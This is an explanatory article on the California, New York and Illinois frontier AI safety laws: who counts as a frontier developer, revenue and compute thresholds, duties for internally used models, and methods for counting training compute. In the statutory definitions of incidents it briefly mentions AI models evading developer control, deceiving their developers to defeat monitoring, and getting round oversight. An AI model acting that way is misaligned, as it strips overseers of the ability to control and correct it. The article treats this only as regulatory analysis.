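# How far state frontier AI laws reach: cloud providers and companies that train or fine-tune large models in-house

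## What the three state frontier AI laws require

California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on "frontier" artificial intelligence (AI) models, the largest and most capable general-purpose models of the day. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA, or SB 53) in September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) in December 2025; lawmakers then rewrote it, and the new version became law in March 2026. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315, or the Illinois Act). Under all three laws, a company that trains a frontier model must publish basic facts when it releases the model, report serious incidents to the state and not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk. Companies with large revenues must do much more.

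Legislators wrote these laws with AI laboratories such as OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. According to the California act's opening findings, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53* (2025), the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily. But the duties apply to anyone who trains a large enough general-purpose model, whatever their line of business. Could they also apply to a firm headquartered outside all three states, such as a North Carolina bank or a Michigan carmaker that trains such a model for its own staff, or a Washington State cloud company that supplies the machines for someone else's training?

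### Some vocabulary

An AI model of this kind consists mainly of a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, which determine what the model produces from a given input. All three laws treat the theft of weights as a safety matter because anyone with a copy of them and enough hardware can run the model.

Developers produce a model's weights in stages. During pre-training, computers process an enormous body of text (often with images and code) and gradually adjust the weights until the model predicts that material well. The result is a foundation model. *SB 53* (2025), a bill analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes such a model as a tool with wide knowledge and skills that developers can adapt to specific tasks. One way to adapt it is fine-tuning, in which the developer continues the training on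 a smaller, chosen set of examples so that the model learns, say, to answer mortgage questions in a bank's house style. A bank that wants its own model therefore does not have to pre-train one. It can fine-tune weights that another company has released, or pay to use another company's model over the internet without handling the weights.

Pre-training a frontier model takes many thousands of specialised chips, and many developers rent them from cloud providers. The provider owns the data centres and sells time on the machines, while its customers decide what to run. So the company that decides to train a model often doesn't own the chips used to train it.

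The three laws identify frontier models by the amount of computation used to train them. The compute threshold is a total of 10^26 operations, each a single arithmetic step by a chip. A chip sustaining 10^15 operations per second would take more than 3,000 years to reach that total, and 10,000 such chips would take about 116 days. Legislators use training computation as a proxy for capability because progress in AI has come largely from using more of it. Where to set the threshold is disputed. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that a broad definition burdens relatively benign models.

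### One template, three states

The laws resemble one another because they all descend from SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that the California legislature passed in 2024 and Governor Newsom vetoed that September. The bill covered models that took 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train, and it required much more than disclosure. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers would have needed safety protocols and a way to shut the whole system down before training began. They would also have had to hire an outside auditor, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Operators of computing clusters would have had duties too. In his veto message, Newsom objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised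 models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill did not consider whether a system operated in a high-risk setting.

Newsom then commissioned a working group of academics and policy experts, whose June 2025 report dealt with transparency, incident reporting and independent evaluation. Wiener rebuilt SB 53 on its recommendations, as Senator Scott Wiener's office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced in July 2025. Opponents won further cuts before the final vote. The committee's list of them includes independent audits, which were to start in 2030, and a reduction of the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The revenue line for the heavier duties rose from $100 million to $500 million, and models below the compute threshold dropped out altogether. (That last change sits oddly with the veto message. The law that Newsom signed is at least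 as focused on the largest models as the bill that Newsom rejected.)

New York's first version was still close to the older, stricter style. It required annual audits and banned deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Hochul signed it on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. The amendments removed the audits, the ban and a section protecting whistleblowers, and adopted California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word, according to *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison of the texts by the law firm Cooley. Some sources still describe the first version. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), for instance, lists a $100 million compute-cost test and a 100-person harm threshold for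 New York, both from the superseded text.

Illinois adopted the same template and restored the audit requirement. The GW Regulatory Studies Center says the three laws look intentionally coordinated. The Daily Herald's report on the signing described the Illinois Act as part of a push for a national framework driven by the states instead of federal regulation. Before signing, Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president ought to be passing similar legislation but had so far been unwilling.

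The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) noted that bills in other states, including Michigan, also moved away from liability and towards transparency after the SB 1047 fight. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Washington think tank CSIS sees an emerging consensus around published safety frameworks.

### What every frontier developer owes

A frontier developer is, roughly, a person who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. In all three states, three duties apply to every frontier developer, whatever its revenue.

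The lightest requirement is the transparency report. A developer must publish it before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A smaller developer need only list a website, a way for the public to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. The "system card" or "model card" that laboratories customarily publish with a new model meets the requirement if it contains those items.

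Deployment means making the model available to a third party. A carmaker that trains a frontier model and keeps it entirely inside the company therefore never has to produce this report. The other two duties don't depend on deployment.

One of these is to report critical safety incidents. The definition is narrow, and it rests on another, "catastrophic risk": a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also take one of a few forms. The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; it carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight; or it evades the control of its developer or user. A critical safety incident is then any of these:

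- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, where death or bodily injury results;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- deception by a model against its own developer, outside a test designed to provoke it, that defeats controls or monitoring and shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

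An intrusion that injures nobody and costs less than a billion dollars will usually fall outside all four. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the TFAIA did not cover the 2026 hack involving OpenAI, and that Wiener called this a mistake. A late amendment listed by the committee helps explain the gap, because it narrowed several categories of incident to those that cause actual harm.

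Finally, a frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. This prohibition does not cover reasonable statements made in good faith.

California and Illinois also protect whistleblowers. Their laws bar frontier developers from retaliating against employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents for disclosing a specific and substantial danger. Developers must also tell these employees their rights.

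### What large frontier developers owe as well

A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. A large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document on how it handles catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities become dangerous, the security of unreleased weights, the use of outside evaluators and the risks of using the model internally. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

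None of the three laws sets a level of safety that the framework must reach. California and Illinois require a description of how the developer "approaches" each topic. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is slightly more demanding and requires a description "in detail" of how the developer "handles" it. In each state, a developer that breaks its own framework breaks the law, but a vague framework is hard to violate. In the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison of the three laws, John Bailey defends mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

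Large developers have two further duties that build on the framework. When they deploy a model, their transparency report must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the role of outside evaluators. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. For a bank or carmaker that trains a frontier model and uses it only internally, the framework and these confidential summaries would be the main continuing obligations.

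New York and Illinois also require large frontier developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. The statement lists the developer's business names, addresses, contacts and significant owners, meaning those who hold at least 5% of a private company or at least 50% of a public one. Developers must renew it every two years in New York and every year in Illinois, or sooner if the facts change. The filers share the cost of running the programme.

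Only Illinois requires an outside audit. A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor examines internal controls and reports any material departure from the act's framework and transparency duties. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The audit checks compliance, so a company with a thin framework could pass if it follows that framework.

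Under Illinois's enrolled act, the requirements for transparency reports, incident reports and disclosure statements start when the act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Only the framework and audit requirements start later, in January 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists most of the duties in a sentence that opens with January 2028, so a reader could think they all start then.

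| | TFAIA (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | Illinois Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit from 1 January 2028 |
| Incident report | 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | 72 hours, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours, to the state emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| If death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
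| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; the new office for disclosure statements | Attorney General; the agency for disclosure statements |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day over disclosure statements | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation; $1,000 a day over disclosure statements |
| Exemptions | None for universities; gives way where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract | New York colleges and universities doing academic AI research; the Empire AI research consortium | None for universities |

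Lawyers disagree about how uniform these laws are. Levi and colleagues call them part of an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine calls them a de facto national standard. The text of the laws better supports the second description, because a developer that complies in California has already done most of what the other two states require. It would still have to report incidents faster, make the ownership filings and pay the fees, and undergo the Illinois audit.

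All three laws also allow compliance with federal rules to substitute for some or all state requirements. California and New York may accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of their own incident reporting. Illinois must designate any federal standard that qualifies, and compliance with that standard can then satisfy the whole act. To qualify, the standard must include audits at least as strict as the state's own.

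### Who can be fined

The main penalty clause in each law applies to "a large frontier developer" that fails to publish or transmit a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or departs from its own framework. No equivalent clause covers smaller frontier developers. A start-up with $400 million in revenue that trains a frontier model must publish a transparency report and report incidents in all three states, but no state can fine it under these clauses if it doesn't.

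In California, an employee who suffers retaliation for whistleblowing can sue, seek an injunction and recover attorney's fees. Once the employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to the company's action, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing anyway. Illinois extended its general whistleblower statute to cover disclosures about violations of the new act. New York has neither provision. All three acts leave a company's obligations under other laws intact.

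This gap helps the bank or the carmaker little, because the revenue test counts gross revenue from every line of business. A big company that has never sold an AI product would enter the upper tier, and face its fines, as soon as it became a frontier developer. The fines are small for firms of that size. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company liable to pay it, although fines for multiple violations can add up. SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or $10 million for a $100 million model.

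New York and Illinois both apply their daily penalty for missing disclosure statements to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a "large frontier model", a term that neither act defines. The better reading is that the penalty covers only large frontier developers, because they are the only ones the section requires to file a disclosure. Read literally, though, the quoted words might seem to cover a cloud company that merely runs someone else's model.

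Of the three laws, only California's has been in force long enough for anyone to have violated it. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August 2026 into an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online. He subpoenaed OpenAI in late September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), and sued in mid-November. The office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. If Pho is right that the TFAIA did not cover the hack, at least part of the case probably rests on other California law. Either way, the defendant is an AI laboratory, so the suit gives little indication of how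 the state would treat a bank.

Incident reports will not quickly give the public more information, since all three states exempt them from public-records requests. Officials must instead publish anonymised totals, the first of which are due from 1 January 2027 in California, a year later in New York and in 2029 in Illinois. New York's requirements may also expand, because its new office can write rules to implement the act and can consider additional reporting or publication requirements. Cooley points out that the TFAIA does not give California's agency that power.

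## Who counts as a frontier developer

All of these duties depend on the definition of a frontier developer, which in California and New York is a person "who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model" and who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold. A company can meet this definition even if nobody outside it uses the model.

*Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Latham & Watkins, calls the threshold definitions in the three states "materially identical". The two numbers, 10^26 and $500 million, are the same, but the surrounding wording differs slightly, which could matter to a company near a threshold.

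### A person who trains a model, or starts to

New York defines "person" broadly. Its list, in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), includes individuals, partnerships and companies, and ends with "any other nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". Illinois has nearly the same list. The word "nongovernmental" excludes public agencies in both states, while California's act does not define "person". For ordinary businesses, the phrase "acting in concert" matters more. If five regional banks pool their money and data to train one model, New York and Illinois could treat them as a single developer and add up their revenues.

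A company becomes a frontier developer when training begins. A carmaker that starts a run planned at 1.2 × 10^26 operations is a frontier developer in California and New York from the first day, because it "intends to use" enough computing power. If it abandons the run a third of the way through, it presumably stops being one, because it has not used that much computing power and no longer intends to.

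Illinois left out the words about intention and covered a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model using that much computing power. Read literally, this gives a developer no duties until training passes that threshold, since the model is not a frontier model before then. But a court would probably include planned runs, because "initiates" would otherwise add almost nothing.

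The Illinois definition is also in the present tense, so a bank that finished its only big training run in 2026 could try to argue that it no longer "trains" anything when the act takes effect in January 2027. But the duties to report incidents and to manage the risks of internal use concern models already in operation, and they would make little sense if a company stopped counting as a developer once training ended.

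A company does not become a frontier developer by buying a finished model outright, even if the purchase includes the weights, although fine-tuning the model later might make it one. New York's bill as first introduced, on file with the New York State Senate, treated the buyer of all the rights in a frontier model as its developer if the seller kept none of them, but the enacted laws have no such rule. If a company buys the developer that trained the model, the acquired company remains a frontier developer, and its new parent's revenue counts towards the $500 million threshold.

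It is harder to say who counts as the developer of a commissioned model. If a bank pays an AI laboratory to pre-train a model, the laboratory has trained it, but the bank has arguably "initiated" the training. If the bank also pays for the chips, it has arguably used the computing power too. No provision deals with this arrangement, and nothing prevents both companies from qualifying as developers of the same model.

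### Which models are foundation models

A frontier model must be a foundation model, which all three states define as an AI model that is "trained on a broad data set", "designed for generality of output" and "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks". None of the states defines "broad", "generality" or "distinctive". New York's first bill covered any AI model above its compute and cost thresholds, including specialised models. Lawmakers excluded those models when they adopted California's definition.

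The table shows how the conditions apply to four models that companies outside the AI industry might build, assuming each took more than 10^26 operations to train.

| Model | Broad data set? | General output? | Wide range of distinctive tasks? | Foundation model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bank's general language model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A drug company's protein model | Arguable | Probably not | Arguable | Probably not |
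| A carmaker's driving model | Arguable | No | Probably not | No |
| A recommendation system | Probably not | No | No | No |

The condition concerns the model's output, so the bank's language model can meet it even if the bank designed the model for banking. A model that can draft an email, summarise a contract and write a program has general output, even if everyone who uses it works for one bank. The bank would have a better argument if it trained the model only on its own documents, because the laws do not specify whether "broad" refers to the range of subjects or the range of sources. But a bank will seldom be able to make this argument, because a language model of this size usually needs trillions of words of training text, far more than a bank is likely to own.

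The protein model is the hardest case to classify. Its training data might cover proteins from every branch of life, which is broad by a biologist's standards, but the data are all of one kind. Chemists might adapt the model to predict a protein's shape, design enzymes or search for antibodies, but it is unclear whether those are "distinctive" tasks or variations on one task. A model that produces only proteins is hard to call general, though, and failing one condition is enough to put it outside the definition. So a specialised biology model probably falls outside the laws, even though their first example of catastrophic risk is expert help with weapons, including biological ones. Newsom criticised SB 1047 for overlooking smaller specialised models, and the same criticism applies to the TFAIA here. The answer would change if the company also trained the model on scientific papers and computer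 code, so that researchers could ask it questions in English.

A driving model learns from footage of many roads and outputs steering and braking commands. Parking and motorway driving are different manoeuvres, but they are hardly a wide range of distinctive tasks. A carmaker would come closer to meeting the definition if it trained one model on general video and text and used it to drive cars, control factory robots and answer mechanics' questions.

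There is some evidence of what legislators had in mind for recommendation systems. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used Netflix's suggestions as its example of "predictive AI", which it distinguished from generative AI. But it based the distinction partly on size, describing predictive systems as trained on "small, specific datasets". That description would not fit a recommender that took 10^26 operations to train. The narrow output is a firmer reason to exclude one, because a system that only ranks films or products lacks generality however much data it was trained on.

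The word "designed" is also unclear when a company builds a model for one purpose and then finds that it can do many other things. The laws do not settle whether the model's narrow design or its general abilities should count. In California, a clause in AGORA's copy of the act directs courts to construe it "liberally" to achieve its purposes, which favours coverage in a close case. The legislature's findings also express a wish to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", but this does not help a large bank behind the frontier.

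### The revenue test

For the $500 million test, a developer adds its affiliates' gross revenue for the previous calendar year to its own. Revenue from any business counts, including groceries, mortgages and car sales, and the test has no geographical limit. Because the test uses gross revenue, a retailer that loses money every year can still exceed the threshold.

Affiliates include a developer's parent companies, subsidiaries and sister companies. A start-up with $5 million in revenue would therefore be a large frontier developer if its majority owner also controlled a supermarket chain with sales of $2 billion. None of the laws defines "control". A majority shareholding surely amounts to control, but a 30% stake with two board seats might not. The same uncertainty applies to cloud companies' investments in AI laboratories. It is also unclear when a buyer's revenue starts to count after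 a takeover. If a carmaker buys a laboratory in June, the natural reading is that the carmaker's revenue for the previous year counts immediately, even though the two companies were not affiliated then. Only the Illinois audit requirement has a grace period, which is 90 days.

New York's original test instead covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It would have covered a young laboratory with $50 million in revenue that had spent $300 million on training, but not a bank with $20 billion in revenue that had spent $80 million on one training run. Under the enacted laws, the bank would be in the upper tier, which carries the framework requirement and the fines, and the laboratory would be in the lower tier. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, a comparison written before Hochul signed New York's bill, noted that the two tests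 could cover different groups of companies.

The spending test would also have left out some companies that only just pass the compute threshold. On chips that sustain 10^15 operations per second, a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations takes about 33 million chip-hours. The run would have cost more than $100 million only if renting each chip in the cloud cost more than about $3 an hour. As computing became cheaper, companies could have trained larger models without spending more than $100 million.

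The revenue and computing-cost tests each have a weakness. Revenue is a poor measure of the resources of a laboratory funded by investors, and a laboratory that can spend $300 million on computing can presumably afford to write a safety framework. But revenue is easier to establish, because it is already in a company's accounts. New York's first bill let "the person doing the training" reasonably assess the cost of computing using average American cloud prices, which would have given a company near the threshold some leeway in its estimate.

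Latham & Watkins advises developers below the thresholds to track their growth. For a national bank or retailer, which passed $500 million in revenue long ago, that means watching the size of its training runs. Most companies will never train a model large enough to reach the threshold. The law firm Falcon Rappaport & Berkman predicted in *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law* that most New York businesses would feel the act only indirectly, through the checks they make on their AI suppliers. The firm was describing the version signed in December 2025, but the later rewrite gives no reason to expect a different result.

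### A model for staff only

Suppose the North Carolina bank, which has $20 billion in revenue, does train a general language model, using 1.2 × 10^26 operations. It keeps the weights on its own servers, where only employees can use them. If all three states' laws reach the bank, which is a separate question, it is a large frontier developer.

It has not deployed the model, however, because a company's own employees are not third parties. The bank therefore owes no transparency report.

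Its other duties remain, and the drafters clearly had internal models in mind when they wrote them. The definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. The incident report must state whether the incident involved internal use. The bank would owe the following:

- **A frontier AI framework.** Among the topics are the decision to use a model "extensively internally" and the risk that the model gets round the bank's oversight. California and New York allow no time to prepare after a company qualifies, so the framework should be on the bank's website on the day training starts. Publishing it will also reveal that the bank has a frontier model or is training one.
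- **Summaries of internal risk assessments.** In California the bank can choose a reasonable alternative to the three-month schedule for itself, while New York's office must agree to any change and the Illinois agency has a say in it too. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page directs developers to file with the California Cybersecurity Integration Center.
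- **Incident reports.** The deadlines are the same as for a public model. So is the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk.
- **Disclosure statements in New York and Illinois.** The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) applies to companies that "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model, so internal operation is enough. Illinois must publish a list of the companies that file, according to the bill text from the Illinois General Assembly, and the bank's name would appear on it.
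- **An annual audit in Illinois from 2028.** The bank must keep the full audit report for as long as a frontier model "is deployed plus 5 years", a formula with no obvious meaning for a model that nobody ever deploys.
- **An anonymous channel for staff in California and Illinois.** Employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents must be able to report dangers through it. The bank must send them monthly updates and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter. California's whistleblower protections extend to dangers from any of the bank's foundation models, including those below the compute threshold.

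The duty to send summaries covers "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so a bank that made no assessment would have nothing to send. The framework partly closes this gap, because it must describe how the bank assesses that risk, and the state can fine a bank that promises quarterly assessments and then skips them.

According to the committee, an earlier version of California's SB 53 required public disclosure of risk assessments for internal models, but late amendments replaced that with confidential summaries. New York's first bill would have gone further. It defined "deploy" to include using a frontier model, so the bank would have had to publish a safety protocol before its staff could use the model, and it could not have let them use it if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable.

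A start-up with $30 million in revenue and the same internal model would only have to report incidents, be truthful about catastrophic risk and, in California and Illinois, protect its whistleblowers.

### Contractors, subsidiaries and customers

The bank's freedom from transparency reports lasts only while no third party can use the model. None of the three laws defines "third party".

Customers are plainly third parties. If the bank puts the model behind the chat window on its website, it has deployed the model and must publish the transparency report by the day customers can first use the chat. The case is different when the model drafts a mortgage letter and an employee checks and sends it, because the customer gets a letter but no access to the model. An automated system that answers customers' emails falls between the two, but it looks more like the chat window, since customers' questions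 go into the model and its answers go straight back to them.

Contractors are harder to classify. A consultant who uses the model for the bank's work is legally a separate person, so on a literal reading the bank has made the model available to a third party for use. The bank would argue that the consultant works as part of its staff and uses the model only for the bank's work. Each law excludes access whose "primary purpose" is developing or evaluating the model, and Illinois adds research. That exclusion covers outside engineers and testers, and probably a banking regulator examining the model. It also slightly weakens the bank's argument, because the drafters would have had less need for an exclusion if people working for the developer were never third parties. A court might well accept the argument for a consultant working in the bank's office. The argument is much weaker for an outsourcing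 firm whose thousands of employees use the model to serve several clients.

Late amendments to SB 53 removed whistleblower protection for contractors. The enacted text covers only employees, although the Future of Privacy Forum lists contractors among those protected.

The laws can be read either way on whether a subsidiary is a third party. They define "affiliate" and use it to add up revenue, but their definition of "deploy" does not mention affiliates. An attorney general could argue that legislators would have mentioned them there if they had wanted to treat a corporate group as one unit, so a subsidiary with its own legal identity is a third party. The company would answer that "third party" normally means an outsider, and that a transparency report is meant to inform the public about a model's release, which has not happened when a bank shares a model with its own insurance arm. The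 company's reading seems more natural, but a large group could avoid the dispute by publishing the report, which would draw mostly on assessments that its framework already calls for.

### A definition under review

California may change these definitions. *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a guide by the law firm Orrick, notes that advances in computing and continued investment could push more models over the threshold and bring in a wider range of developers. The act therefore requires the Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer every year. The department can only recommend changes to the legislature. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but late amendments removed that power.

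The review could help the bank, because its stated aim is a definition that covers developers "who are themselves at the frontier of artificial intelligence development", and a bank whose model barely passes 10^26 operations may be far behind the leading laboratories. The department must also consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A company can plan its computing in advance, but it may not know which tier it will be in next year, and the three conditions for a foundation model are not simple to apply to a protein model.

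Outside verification is weakest for models that a company uses only internally. A laboratory that sells access to a frontier model can hardly hide it, but if the bank trains one for its staff and files nothing, the states may learn of it only from an employee or a supplier. The department accepted public comments until 1 June 2026, and its first report is due by 1 January 2027. In August 2026, the page *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* in California Agency Reports, the state's online register, showed no report on file.

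## How training compute is counted

Developers estimate the number of operations in a training run, either from the design of the model or from the machines that trained it, and California's act doesn't specify which estimate to use. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, noted that no standard method existed but thought the details unimportant, because the compute in the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for a laboratory that will soon be far past any fixed threshold, but a bank that trains one model close to the threshold needs to know which estimate to use.

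The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) are the closest thing to an official answer, and they address most of the questions that the state laws leave open. The Commission wrote them for the European Union's AI Act, which puts extra duties on general-purpose models above 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. They have no force in California, New York or Illinois, and they are not binding even in Europe (European Commission, *General FAQ*).

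### Two estimates

The estimate from the model's design is a short formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments into which developers split the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight needed to train on one token. To process the token, a chip multiplies each weight by a number and adds the result to a running sum, which makes two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 16.7 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.67 × 10^13, or almost exactly 10^26 operations. The European Commission gives the example of a small language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which takes 7.5 × 10^22 operations, less than a thousandth of the threshold.

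Many large models use only some of their parameters for any one token, and only those active parameters belong in the formula. A trillion-parameter model that activates 50 billion parameters per token would need about 333 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26. Tokens count every time the model processes them. One model in the Commission's examples had just 61 billion tokens of data, but its developer ran through them 164 times, which makes about 10 trillion. So a bank with a modest archive of its own can't assume that training on it will take little compute.

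The estimate from the hardware multiplies four numbers:

compute = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical peak that goes into useful work. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for other calculations to finish. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, puts typical utilisation in language-model training at between 20% and 60%.

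Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. They recommend reporting both figures and judging the model by their geometric mean (although their annex specifies the harmonic mean). Suppose a carmaker's model comes to 0.8 × 10^26 by the formula and 1.12 × 10^26 by the hardware logs. The geometric mean is 0.95 × 10^26, just under the 10^26 threshold. California's act doesn't specify which of the three numbers counts, and it doesn't allow a margin of error, whereas the European Commission accepts any method that the developer judges accurate to within 30%.

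### What 10^26 operations cost

Nvidia's H100, for several years the standard chip for training large models, has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% utilisation, it performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. A training run of 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and, at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, cost about $140 million. With 10,000 chips, the run would last 289 days. Few developers would wait that long, since Erben and colleagues put the usual length of a large run at two to four months. To finish in 90 days, the bank would need about 32,000 chips.

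The table shows results under different assumptions. The B200 is a later Nvidia chip with a 16-bit peak of roughly 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second. Its $4 price is also an assumption.

| Chip and arithmetic | Utilisation | Chip-hours for 10^26 | Price per hour | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 20% | 140 million | $2 | $280 million |
| H100, 16-bit | 40% | 69 million | $2 | $140 million |
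| H100, 16-bit | 60% | 47 million | $2 | $94 million |
| B200, 16-bit | 40% | 31 million | $4 | $123 million |
| B200, 8-bit | 40% | 15 million | $4 | $62 million |

At the same utilisation, the B200 makes the run cheaper if it rents for less than about $4.50 an hour. The bigger saving in the table comes from 8-bit arithmetic, which uses shorter, less precise numbers and lets a chip do about twice as many operations per second. An 8-bit operation counts the same towards the threshold as a 16-bit one, so a company that switches reaches 10^26 operations in about half the time and at about half the cost.

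These figures cover chip rental for one successful run and exclude staff, data and experiments. They will keep falling. Erben and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the performance a dollar buys improves by around 30% a year. At that rate, a $140 million run would cost about $64 million after three years and $38 million after five. Even at $140 million, the run would cost a bank with $20 billion in annual revenue 0.7% of that revenue. Supporters of SB 53, quoted in a California Legislature analysis of the bill, said that companies above the threshold "are spending hundreds of millions of dollars" on training. That is already doubtful, and it will become less true each year the threshold stays the same.

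### What goes into the total

California's act settles one large question. The total must include the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material ..." that the developer applies. (Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which the model produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make good answers more likely.)

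Heim and Koessler argued for counting only pre-training compute. They reasoned that fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and that developers fine-tune so often that re-measuring each time would be impractical. But a year later, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, reported that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model in later training stages. They recommended counting everything that directly updates the final weights.

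Beyond that, much remains open:

| Compute spent on | California's act | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling answers in reinforcement learning | Probably counts | Counts under the general rule | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data | Not addressed | Counts, unless the data are public | Doesn't count if the data are reusable |
| Failed runs and experiments | Not addressed | Doesn't count if only the lessons survive | Doesn't count |
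| Training a separate teacher or reward model | Not addressed | Doesn't count | Usually doesn't count |
| Training models that are later merged | Not addressed | Counts | Counts, with any shared base counted once |
| Low-precision arithmetic | Counts in full | Counts in full | Counts in full |

**Synthetic data** is text that one model generates for training another. The Commission counts all the computation used to generate it, including text the developer discards, because a recital to the AI Act names synthetic data generation as part of training compute. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter. If the bank has a trillion-parameter model generate 50 trillion tokens and keeps the best tenth, that takes 10^26 operations, so under the Commission's rule the bank reaches the threshold before training starts. Erben and colleagues would count none of it. They compare reusable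 synthetic text to text written by people, and doubt that anyone could audit a data set to find out which model wrote what. California's wording fits their view better, since preparing data is not naturally part of a "training run". But California's act says what the total "shall include" and doesn't say that the list is complete.

**Sampling** is harder to leave out, because the model has to produce answers before anyone can score them, and the act expressly includes "computing for" reinforcement learning. For example, the bank might start with a model that has a trillion active parameters and has already used 8.4 × 10^25 operations in pre-training. The bank then samples six trillion tokens of answers, which takes 1.2 × 10^25 operations, and trains on one trillion of them, which takes 0.6 × 10^25. Counting the sampling raises the total from 9.0 × 10^25 to 1.02 × 10^26, which makes the result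 a frontier model. Sampling can add a far larger share than this. Erben and colleagues cite AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that learned from games against itself, in which choosing each move took about 500 times as much computation as training on it.

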